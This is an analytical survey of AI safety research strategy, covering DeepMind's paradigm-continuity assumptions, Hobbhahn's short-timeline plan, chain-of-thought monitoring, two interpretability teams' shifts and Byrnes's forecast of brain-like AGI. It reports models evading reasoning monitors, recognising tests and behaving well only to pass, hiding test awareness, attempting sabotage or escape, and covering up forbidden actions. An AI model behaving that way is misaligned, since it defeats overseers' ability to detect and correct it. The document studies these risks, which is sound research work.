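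A stall in LLM progress may be only partly reassuring. If continued progress discourages investment in alternatives, as the fifth claim holds, then a stall should encourage it. Companies with huge research budgets and no further gains from scaling would have good reason to look for other methods, and one of these could replace LLMs some years later. Researchers would at least have had a warning and some time to study the new method. They would have neither if a much better method appeared while LLMs were still improving, and a company's safety measures could then be ready on time but designed for the wrong kind of system.

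### Small steps in ability

Paradigm continuity leaves open the step from today's models to much stronger ones, so Shah and colleagues also assume approximate continuity, meaning that general ability will not make large, sudden jumps as long as computation, data and research effort rise gradually. Under this assumption, researchers can test a method repeatedly as models improve and find out when one of its premises stops being true. Their plan has to work only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and they can defer preparing for anything beyond them.

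This assumption allows some surprises, if they are not too large, frequent or general. A model that suddenly becomes good at one narrow task will probably still lack other skills it needs to carry out a dangerous plan.

The evidence for gradual progress in general ability is fairly good. Shah and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error rate across 17 tasks to within one percentage point using a twentieth of the computation needed to train it. Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. In the research on sudden gains, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which performance jumped from chance to above 90%. They describe two, a set of mathematical word problems and a task chosen to mislead language models. In both, training computation increased roughly tenfold or more between tests, and smaller increases would probably have shown intermediate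 scores.

Mowshowitz called this assumption "scary as all hell". He thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already relatively discontinuous, at least to outsiders, and expected larger jumps once AI was improving AI. He agreed that companies should mostly plan for gradual progress, but wanted them to also have an emergency plan, including who may stop an experiment and what happens next.

His second objection matters more for experiments on current models. Even if ability rises smoothly, behaviour may change abruptly once a new strategy, such as deceiving supervisors, becomes worthwhile. Approximate continuity therefore does not rule out a safety method failing suddenly.

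Shah has made a similar distinction. In an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 4 December 2025, he said an unexpected leap in ability was unlikely. But he said a model's tendency to do harm could change considerably from one version to the next, because small changes in the later stages of training can have large effects. He also saw the good behaviour of current models as weak evidence about the future. His original worries were about systems whose arguments people struggle to follow, or that reason in ways people cannot read, and he thought current systems were not yet capable enough to raise those problems.

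Rohin Shah favours experiments on present models because researchers can start on the underlying problems, such as oversight and interpretability, and improve their methods as models get stronger. He acknowledged that methods developed on AI that could not take over must eventually work on AI that could, and that a misaligned model might behave well until then. He described prosaic alignment research as fixing what is going wrong now and forecasting what will go wrong with the next few models, over perhaps a year. His team often plans further ahead, with a horizon of three months to five years depending on the project, according to *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*.

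Approximate continuity also implies nothing about calendar time. Suppose that four generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous system. If each takes a year, researchers can run two six-month experiments on every generation. If AI progresses ten times as fast, the steps in ability are just as small, but each generation lasts about five weeks, and a six-month experiment started today would still be running when the dangerous system arrived.

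Shah and colleagues answer that AI would have to speed up safety research as well. Shah told 80,000 Hours that this needs little preparation because prosaic alignment research closely resembles capabilities research, so a system that accelerates one should accelerate the other. This is another advantage of working within the current paradigm, and it matters more if timelines are short. Agent foundations research would not automatically benefit, since a system that is good at improving neural networks may not be good at clarifying the concept of an agent.

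A paradigm change could remove this support too. Shah and colleagues accept that a large enough shift might change the rate of progress and challenge approximate continuity. Researchers would then be unsure whether their experimental results applied to the new kind of system, and might have fewer intermediate models to test them on.

### What the team changed by July 2026

In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar of DeepMind's safety team wrote that the 2025 paper "remains the best place to read our overarching vision". They announced no changes to its assumptions about timelines or the current AI paradigm.

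The team did change its choice of research. It had favoured more conceptual approaches to alignment that it thought could scale to superintelligence. It had avoided the everyday alignment problems of Gemini, Google's main family of models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. In a newer line of work called Deep Alignment, the team looks for projects likely to generalise to future systems and puts them into practice with the people who build Gemini. One study examined which parts of Gemini's later training determine how safely it behaves.

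Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change:

- **Similarity.** Current models are probably similar enough to future systems that can substantially accelerate AI research for progress on aligning them to transfer directly.
- **Path dependence.** Choices made now may affect the alignment of later systems. Whether models keep reasoning in text that people can read is one example.
- **Short timelines.** Gemini models of the near future might drive AI research themselves, in which case those particular models need to be aligned.

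The first reason concerns whether research on current models transfers to later ones. The second requires some continuity between generations of models, but could apply whether AGI is near or far. The third concerns when AGI will arrive.

Continuity in the wide sense can't explain why the team changed its mind. Learning and search were as central to AI when the team avoided work on Gemini as when it began that work, and the 2025 paper already assumed that they would remain so. In the meantime, current models had become more capable, and so closer to the systems the team was worried about. Greater closeness usually means that those systems will arrive sooner, but not always. If governments halted the training of new models for ten years, the systems would arrive about a decade later, but today's models would remain just as similar to the next ones developers built. Alignment research on today's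 models could then still be justified by that similarity, but not by short timelines.

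## Research plans made to pay off within a few years

Google DeepMind's plan has to work whether AGI arrives soon or late. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn asked for a plan that only had to work if AGI arrived soon. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He imagined an AI company that fully believes it will build AGI by 2027 and promises to follow his plan, but will not accept a delay of more than three months.

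His median forecast was that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He thought people who expected slower progress should still give this scenario more than a 10% chance, and that this was enough to require a plan. Nearly two years later, Lifland and colleagues gave almost the same date for a superhuman AI researcher.

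Hobbhahn's date depended partly on the current paradigm continuing to work, since one of his three reasons for it was that he saw no major obstacle left. He expected automated researchers to come by default from scaling the existing recipe of a large training run on text, further training by reward, and software that lets the model act as an agent. He had once given a 30% chance that models would fail to make good use of extra computation while answering, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 models changed his mind.

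### Two goals and two layers

Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. The first was to secure the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by the time it could replace a top researcher. If someone stole the weights, or the model copied itself elsewhere, nobody could ensure that the company's safety measures were still used. The second was to ensure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, was not successfully scheming (secretly working against its developers). The company could then use that AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year and apply the results to aligning the next system.

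He made several assumptions that he called conservative:

- Alignment methods will improve, but none will become strong enough to rely on alone.
- Governments will not pass major new laws or agree on major treaties.
- No company will be willing to stop racing.
- AGI will be a transformer trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. It may have a better memory, but its core architecture and training will be the same.

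Assuming weak methods and passive governments is conservative, because both make the problem harder and a plan that copes with them should also work if things go better. The last assumption, paradigm continuity, makes the problem easier, because improved versions of today's methods would still fit the AI that companies build. A plan that relies on continuity could fail if the assumption is wrong.

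Hobbhahn divided the work into two layers. The first is what he thought any acceptable plan needs. Developers should keep models reasoning in text that people can read, learn much more about how scheming arises, build better tests, and improve security. They should also monitor models and limit the harm a scheming model could do, relying more on those limits if models' reasoning becomes unreadable. The second layer includes better training methods for current models, research on interpretability and oversight, openness about companies' plans, and a stronger safety culture. He compared the plan to fitting a car with brakes before considering seat belts or airbags.

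The deadline most clearly affects the second layer. Hobbhahn wanted fundamental research to continue, but called figuring out the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet" when time is short. He mainly meant empirical research on interpretability and on supervising models that are more capable than people, much of which already uses existing models. The deadline therefore led him to favour work on present models that would become useful sooner over other work on present models that would take longer.

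### A plan that depends on readable reasoning

Modern models often write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Hobbhahn wanted this text to remain legible, so that people can understand it, and faithful, so that it reflects the real reasons for what the model does. He thought developers should accept twice the cost for ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost when the stakes are high, if that kept the reasoning understandable. He also thought they should give less priority to designs such as Meta's COCONUT, which removes the visible chain of thought.

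Hobbhahn wanted protections that would be ready by 2027 because of the deadline, but he chose this one because the models of the time happened to reason in text, which he considered a piece of luck. If they had reasoned without text, he would have needed a different main defence, even with the same deadline.

He wrote that the chain of thought might stop being legible or faithful even if the core architecture stayed the same, so his assumption about the paradigm doesn't guarantee this feature either. He also noticed a tension in his plan, since a company that refuses a delay of more than three months might also refuse to make sacrifices for readable reasoning.

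In July 2025, Hobbhahn and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and answers, but the opportunity is fragile because changes in training, data or scale might stop the method from working.

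By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had evidence that this was happening. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. It also cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), "harder to monitor" means that the reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

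Chain-of-thought monitoring became less reliable again with GPT-6 Astra's successor. Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. He added that monitors which see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes at OpenAI. They could not measure monitorability directly at every stage of development, so they used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models that predicted text better, and models with some changes in architecture, were better at solving problems without a chain of thought. Reinforcement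 learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

Two of these causes, better text prediction and more reinforcement learning, are expected if the current paradigm continues. Continued scaling can therefore weaken a safety method that someone chose because they expected scaling to continue. An earlier date for AGI would not reduce this loss much. Suppose each generation of models puts 20% less of its important reasoning into text than the one before. After four generations, 41% of the original share is left, whether they take one year or eight.

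Short timelines should make a change of architecture less likely, because developers would have less time to make one. But such a change may already have begun. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes concern over reports that Astra can pass information through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. A network with recurrent depth would still be a large neural network trained on text, so most definitions of the current paradigm would include it.

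The evidence from 2026 supports Hobbhahn's decision to prepare for unreadable reasoning as well, and shows how quickly a method that relies on one feature of current models can lose its value. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do what OpenAI now expects of it. The post also says that OpenAI has no promising backup, although the company is investing more in other methods.

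### Government action under the same deadline

The first commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that his plan leaves almost everything to AI companies because it assumes that governments will not react in time. The commenter considered this assumption reasonable, but argued that a short timeline could equally well lead to a plan based on government action. Such a plan might include:

- showing officials what dangerous capabilities look like, and training people to explain the risk of misalignment to them;
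- preparing governments to detect and respond to an emergency;
- deciding what the trailing companies should do if one company gets far ahead;
- drafting proposals for an international project or for ways to verify an agreement, in case governments suddenly want them.

The commenter answered the objection that laws and treaties take years by saying that governments sometimes move very quickly after a shock, as the United States did when it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Few people had expected ChatGPT to increase the American government's interest in AI as much as it did. Preparation could therefore be worthwhile even if a government is unlikely to act in any particular year.

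For any given date, which plan is better depends on how likely governments are to act, how much their action would help, and how well the technical methods would work without it. Some experiments on current models would be useful under either plan, since Hobbhahn also wanted demonstrations that policymakers could understand. A demonstration of deception can persuade officials to prepare even if the result does not transfer to AGI, as long as it gives them an accurate idea of the risk.

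### DeepMind's interpretability team

Hobbhahn was planning for a hypothetical company, but two interpretability teams have made similar choices about their own work and explained why. Both had worked on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding the processes inside it. Its most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer the whole network.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers start from a problem that matters for making AGI go well, then choose a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem that they can attempt on today's models. Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest methods first on that task.

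Their main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested. When the team subtracted this pattern while the model was running, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The team did not need a complete explanation of the model to do this.

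Nanda, Engels and colleagues contrast this with their own research on sparse autoencoders, which occupied them for much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hoped that each component would correspond to an understandable concept. The team measured its progress mainly by how accurately the components reproduced the original activity, but nobody knew how much an improvement on this measure mattered. The team learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built from the components would generalise better to new kinds of data, but the classifiers mostly did not. The components were still useful for discovering unexpected things, such as that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person.

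They give several reasons for the change. Current models show behaviour worth studying that earlier ones did not, such as awareness of being tested. Progress on ambitious reverse-engineering had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. Researchers can also easily fool themselves without a measurable task. After interviewing Nanda, Wiblin summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

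The team wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years. It thinks AGI is likely enough within two to five years to make work that is useful in that period especially valuable. But it adds that quick feedback would still matter if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. The team thinks either reason is enough to support some of its approach.

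This is unusually close to the test of changing one belief while holding the other fixed. If AGI were 20 years away, the team would feel less urgency but would still prefer research with measurable steps. Short timelines strengthen the case for its approach, but the approach doesn't depend on them.

### Anthropic's interpretability team

Lindsey announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had mainly pursued a complete account of how neural networks work. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of detail.

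Anthropic's team focuses more on problems that already exist. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did this. Anthropic also wants to catch such behaviour as it happens and predict how training will affect later models. Because models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide, the team considers it more urgent to inspect their internal activity directly.

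Lindsey also found that a complete account of a model's mechanisms was hard to achieve, but that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this translation. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first describes a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

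This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but they became more informative as it continued. Anthropic used the descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings in their case studies with independent methods. Lindsey reported that Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this kind, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

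The two teams' reasons compare as follows:

| Kind of reason | Google DeepMind's team | Anthropic's team |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | AGI may come within 2–5 years, which adds weight to quick work | A near date for AGI is not among the reasons above |
| **Present need** | Secondary; today's models mainly stand in for future ones | Existing models misbehave, and their written reasoning reveals less |
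| **Tractability** | Reverse-engineering disappointed; newer models make more questions testable | A complete account proved difficult; translation into text is working |
| **Feedback** | Central; measurable tasks show whether research is making progress | Less central; Lindsey uses such tasks mainly as a final check |

The entry on feedback for Anthropic comes from Nanda, Engels and colleagues, who asked Lindsey to compare the two approaches. Lindsey's team often starts with an interesting question and explores it without a measurable goal. On one project, the team spent a month or two asking what a model's "Assistant" character is before finding anything it could turn into a task. The two teams have similar priorities but don't agree on how much feedback researchers need along the way.

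Anthropic's period of 6 to 18 months refers to when the research should become useful, not to when AGI will arrive. The need to investigate current misbehaviour is enough to explain it. Short timelines may still have influenced the team, since Anthropic's head expects AGI soon. But the reasons above would justify much of the same work at a company that had the same misbehaving models and expected AGI in 2050.

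### Why a switch to quick work is ambiguous

A lower chance of success can lead to the same decision as a shorter deadline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reverse-engineering a network would take eight years and, if it succeeded, would be worth ten times as much as eight years of pragmatic work:

| AGI arrives in | Chance that reverse-engineering succeeds | Its value compared with pragmatic work | Better choice |
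|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% | 5 times as much | Reverse-engineering |
| 20 years | 5% | Half as much | Pragmatic work |
| 4 years | 50%, given eight years | Nothing, because it cannot finish | Pragmatic work |

A team's move from the first row to pragmatic work does not by itself show whether its forecast or its opinion of the research changed. Both teams say their opinion of the research changed. The comparison also gives partial reverse-engineering no value, which is too harsh, because both teams still use tools and skills from the ambitious programme.

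The ambitious programme may also deserve more patience than either team now gives it. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post argued that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. This is a fair warning against requiring every project to show quick results. But we remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, so their examples don't show how often open-ended research fails. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call ambitious work one bet among several, and argue only that an additional researcher is more likely to be useful elsewhere.

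### Quick experiments and slow theory

In all three cases, the time available affects which experiments people choose. Hobbhahn gave lower priority to fundamental research on interpretability and oversight. The two teams moved away from reverse-engineering networks, even though that was already research on existing neural networks and depended heavily on the current paradigm. The time available can therefore change which projects on current models take priority, even if the paradigm stays the same. For the two teams, however, tractability and present need explain much of the change.

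The paradigm still affects how long results stay useful. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think interpretability research on models far from future systems is mostly useful for its methods, since few findings about those models will be directly useful later. For example, the pattern Lindsey's team subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 may be useless for another model, but researchers can repeat the procedure. With some changes, the procedure might also work on a new kind of neural network. Natural language autoencoders need more continuity, because they start from copies of a model that can already write.

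These choices are poor evidence that short timelines favour present-model work over theory. An interpretability researcher who drops sparse autoencoders to study test awareness has not compared either project with agent foundations. The DeepMind team also advises researchers to use their comparative advantage, and the team's own advantage is in working with the internals of neural networks. A mathematician who followed the same advice might choose theory.

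The DeepMind team is sceptical of long-term bets without clear milestones, and thinks research with feedback makes faster progress for the same effort. This would be a reason to prefer experiments over much theoretical work whether timelines are short or long. It would not apply to theory that can be checked along the way, for instance by computer-verified proof.

Hobbhahn even suggested that a short timeline could favour conceptual work. If AIs will soon be able to carry out research projects, people might do better to write a hundred good proposals for them than to run a few experiments themselves. He had not thought this through and thought there might be overwhelming objections. But his suggestion is based on the same 2027 date as the rest of his plan, and under it people would spend the remaining time working out which questions to ask.

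## Byrnes's forecast of a different kind of AI

Hobbhahn's plan assumed that AGI would be a transformer. Steven Byrnes, by contrast, thinks language models will never become superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that someone will discover a different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain, and that it will lead to superintelligence in "probably 5–25 years". He therefore rejects paradigm continuity but doesn't expect AGI to be far away.

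Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in alignment, AI safety and AI governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If asked directly, many agree that AI might change in important ways first. He complains that they then answer every other question about the future as if it won't.

### The argument from the cortex

By AGI, Byrnes means a system that could, for example, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Groups of people can do this. He thinks LLMs never will, no matter how much developers train them or how much software they build around them, because LLMs lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Companies compensate for this with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

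His main evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories, but a correct and complete one would let programmers simulate a cortex with all the abilities of a real one, and existing simulations fall far short of that.

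Byrnes concludes that a single AGI design could learn whatever a job requires, much as a person can get better at piloting an unfamiliar robot by remote control within a few hours, without anyone starting a research project first.

The brain proves that some algorithm can reach human intelligence without copying the writing of millions of people, but that doesn't rule out LLMs reaching it another way. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, wrote that he avoids giving his detailed reasons for expecting LLMs to plateau in public, because if they are right they could help someone build AGI sooner. This is a responsible policy, but it means outsiders can't check the claim his forecast most depends on.

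### One graphics card and thirty person-years

Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could run a human-level AI of this kind, and even train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would be about 2 × 10²², a fiftieth of what Cotra estimates a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Training with so little computation would require a break with existing methods, which Byrnes predicts but Cotra discounted. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

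He also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take very little research, "maybe 0–30 person-years". He thinks this stage would last at most two years, in which a team of fifteen could do thirty person-years of work. By his reading, the same step takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence.

The count starts when the new AI first does something clearly relevant to AGI, such as useful intellectual work that LLMs can't do. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty comes before that point. LLMs gain ability quickly by imitating human text, but it is less clear how they can go far beyond it. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He argues that anything that could stop such a system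 short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from using language or doing useful work. Once it reached human level, developers could improve it in obvious ways, such as adding artificial neurons, speeding it up, or letting copies pool what they learn.

### Why the safety work has to come first

Suppose that superintelligence arrives in 2040. If it develops from LLMs, researchers will have had well over a decade to test their methods on increasingly capable models. But if Byrnes is right, the algorithm behind it may still look like an obscure academic topic in 2038. He also doesn't rule out that a single training run could take a system from irrelevance to superintelligence within a week. In that case, anyone who waited for a warning would have at most two years to prepare, whether superintelligence arrived in 2031, 2040 or 2050.

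Byrnes therefore thinks it matters little for decisions whether superintelligence is 5 or 25 years away. Wentworth based a similar conclusion on the time people need to implement an idea, while Byrnes bases his on the time between warning and arrival. A later date would still help by leaving more years to prepare, but people would be preparing for the same thing.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also rejects two ways for alignment research to catch up at the last minute. One is to have the new AI do the research. He thinks that by the time it was good enough to help, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier, because that would need only a little more tinkering, while alignment would need difficult conceptual work. The other is for governments to slow AI development. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford the training, and regulators who watched only giant data centres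 would miss most of them. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help the researchers trying to replace them, who can present their own work as the safer alternative.

### Studying brains instead of language models

Byrnes can't experiment on the algorithm he forecasts, because nobody has written it, so he studies the brain, which already runs it. He divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part that steers the learning with innate drives such as hunger. In an AI, a reward function would steer the learning by scoring what happens. Without one, nothing would lead the AI to choose one action over another. A game-playing program whose reward was always zero, for example, would keep acting at random. Byrnes wants to know which drives make people care about one another, so that programmers could build something similar into an AGI. Neuroscientists have found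 small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and aggression, and he expects the human hypothalamus to have them too.

A reward function also creates a dilemma. With enough training, the AI comes to want exactly what the function rewards, including behavior its designers would hate. If training stops earlier, the designers don't know precisely what the AI wants or how its desires will change in new situations.

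Byrnes isn't trying to bring about brain-like AGI. He compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, and hopes that the people trying to build it keep failing until there is a much better plan.

Like experiments on LLMs, his approach uses an existing system as a stand-in for one that doesn't exist. If he is right about the algorithm, a human brain is a closer model of superintelligence than Claude is.

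### What would carry over from language models

Byrnes has written that most research on aligning and controlling LLMs doesn't apply to the AI he expects, and that he only skims it. The main reason is that the two kinds of AI get their abilities differently. He thinks LLMs still get most of theirs by imitating people, and much less from training by reward. Imitation gives them human habits, good and bad, and helps keep their written reasoning readable. He expects an AI that gets its abilities from reward to pursue that reward ruthlessly.

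His view has different implications for different lines of work:

| Line of work | How useful it would be for a brain-like AI |
|---|---|
| Shaping the character that an LLM has learned from human text | Not very, because the AI would not get its abilities by imitation |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | Probably not very, for the same reason |
| Testing what a model can do before release | Limited, because the AI would keep learning and might later work out what it had failed to understand in the test |
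| Studying how training by reward leads models to cheat | Relevant, but the problem would be much more severe |
| General reasoning about agents, such as why they seek power or learn the wrong goal | Very, because it does not depend on how an agent works inside |
| Procedures for testing a dangerous AI in isolation | Very, if people work them out in advance |

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes wrote that the AI he studies would learn from reward and use a model of the world, and that whether it used deep neural networks would matter little for safety. DeepMind's broad definition of the current paradigm, which emphasises learning and search, might cover such a system. The paradigm could then continue in DeepMind's sense while much of the safety research on LLMs became useless.

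Byrnes accepts that he could be wrong about LLMs and would like more people to work on their dangers too, but he considers brain-like AGI more dangerous and more neglected.

To see how much neglect can matter, suppose an extra researcher's value in a scenario is inversely proportional to the number of people already working on it. If 95% of the field works on LLMs and 5% on other kinds of AI, an extra researcher does 19 times as much good in the second group, if its scenario occurs. Joining that group is then the better choice if its scenario is more than 5% likely. This assumes that both groups can make equally good progress, which is doubtful when one has no system to test.

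Byrnes noticed that some of his colleagues said AGI had at least a 50% chance of being very different from present AI, but acted as if it were certain to be an LLM or something close to one. His charitable explanation was that the LLM scenario is more urgent and tractable, and his uncharitable one was that they did not really believe what they said.

### Would someone have found it already?

If a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, one might expect someone to have found it already, given how much money it would make. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano, and DeepMind used a similar argument when it said it knew of no mature alternative to the current paradigm. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they first became possible, but he gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples that did. Statisticians were also confused about cause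 and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

Byrnes's best reply is again the cortex, which runs a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has worked out. This is a good reason to think there is something left to find, but much weaker evidence about when someone will find it. Decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced the algorithm, and it could easily take another 50 years. Byrnes accepts that it may take more than 25.

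### Could language models get there first?

Byrnes disagrees with people who expect LLMs to reach superintelligence before anything else does. He says LLMs will not reach it, "not soon, not ever", and that the world will find out quite soon who is right.

A more difficult possibility is that LLMs will invent the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects LLMs to help human researchers, as programming tools and search engines do, but not to replace them. He also says it wouldn't matter much for alignment who discovered the algorithm, because the resulting AI would be just as dangerous.

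But it could greatly change how much time is available. If a company already had 10,000 automated researchers working at human speed, and could divide the work among them, they would finish thirty person-years of research in about a day. The same researchers could have spent the preceding months on safety, as Nesov suggested. Byrnes's case for preparing in advance would still hold, but people would no longer have to do all the preparation themselves.

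### Would the change be gradual?

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes that a new kind of AI would probably arrive gradually. Developers could get useful results from an early, weak version by combining it with LLMs or training it partly by imitation. It would also work on huge clusters before it worked on cheap hardware. Greenblatt expected someone to automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

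Byrnes and Greenblatt both use the game of Go as evidence. Byrnes says AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little to go far beyond it. Greenblatt points out that Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that going from a skilled player to one far better than any human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help a brain-like learner. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. If her brain instead made her repeat his words in every similar situation, she would probably learn less. Greenblatt thinks people do learn from imitation, and that an AI with far more data could benefit from it more than they do.

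The amount of warning depends heavily on how quickly the new algorithm becomes efficient. Suppose the first working version needs 1,000 times as much computation as the one Byrnes describes, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about as many as training GPT-4 took, so a large AI company could easily afford it. If efficiency then tripled every year, as it did for LLMs, Byrnes's version would be more than six years away, and researchers could study its predecessors in the meantime. They would have three years if efficiency improved tenfold each year, and none if a single insight closed the gap.

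Byrnes expects something close to the last case. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argued that the long series of efficiency gains in LLMs, to the extent it is real, came from their heavy dependence on data and computation, and that a brain-like AI would not share this dependence. That could be true, but it is a prediction about an algorithm nobody has seen. Greenblatt's comparison with LLMs is better supported. He thinks their core design would fit in a 30-page guide, yet developers needed years to make it work as well as it does now. So even if the core of intelligence is simple, researchers may get more warning than Byrnes expects.

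### How new would a new paradigm be?

Since 2023, Byrnes has objected to some sceptics' argument that AGI must be far away if LLMs cannot become AGI. Deep learning was a backwater in 2012, and LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks ten or twenty years is more than enough time for someone to invent, refine and scale up a technique that hardly exists today.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, attacked the same argument by asking how much of a new paradigm AGI would need. He arranged the history of AI as a family tree:

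- neural networks in the 1950s;
- networks with several layers in 1967;
- modern deep learning in 2010;
- the transformer in 2017;
- chatbots that learn from human feedback in 2022;
- models that reason at length before answering in 2024.

If AGI is not an LLM, it will branch off somewhere on this tree. Alexander thinks it will very likely use neural networks, as the brain does, and probably deep learning. LeCun would have it branch off after deep learning but before the transformer, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. The degree of continuity therefore depends on how recent an ancestor AGI shares with LLMs.

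To estimate dates, Alexander used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain number of years will probably last about as long again. If the last advance of a given size came *a* years ago, one form of the rule gives the chance of waiting more than *t* years for another as:

P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

The median wait for another advance equals the age of the last one of that size, and there is a 25% chance that it comes within a third of that time. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so another advance of that size has a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance of coming within three. For an advance the size of deep learning, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of it coming within about five. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs such an advance should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about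 when people who believe in LLMs expect it.

The table applies the formula to three possible branches, and adds the safety work that might no longer apply:

| Size of advance needed | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 25 years | Safety work at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the transformer (2017) | 36% | 74% | Reading written reasoning; shaping a character learned from text |
| As large as deep learning (2010) | 24% | 61% | Also tools for reading the inside of deep networks |
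| As large as networks with several layers (1967) | 8% | 30% | Also most other results about how neural networks learn |

Byrnes's algorithm probably belongs in one of the last two rows, since he says that brains have neural networks but not deep ones. If so, his forecast of 5 to 25 years is shorter than the rule implies. Alexander also thinks the rule predicts progress that is too slow, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI will add to their efforts.

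Lindy's Law is a weak basis for a forecast because its answer depends on which past events one counts. AGI might also need several advances instead of one, and an idea takes time to become a product. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, for example. Alexander answers that most of those years went into scaling up, and that companies already have the computers to scale up the next idea.

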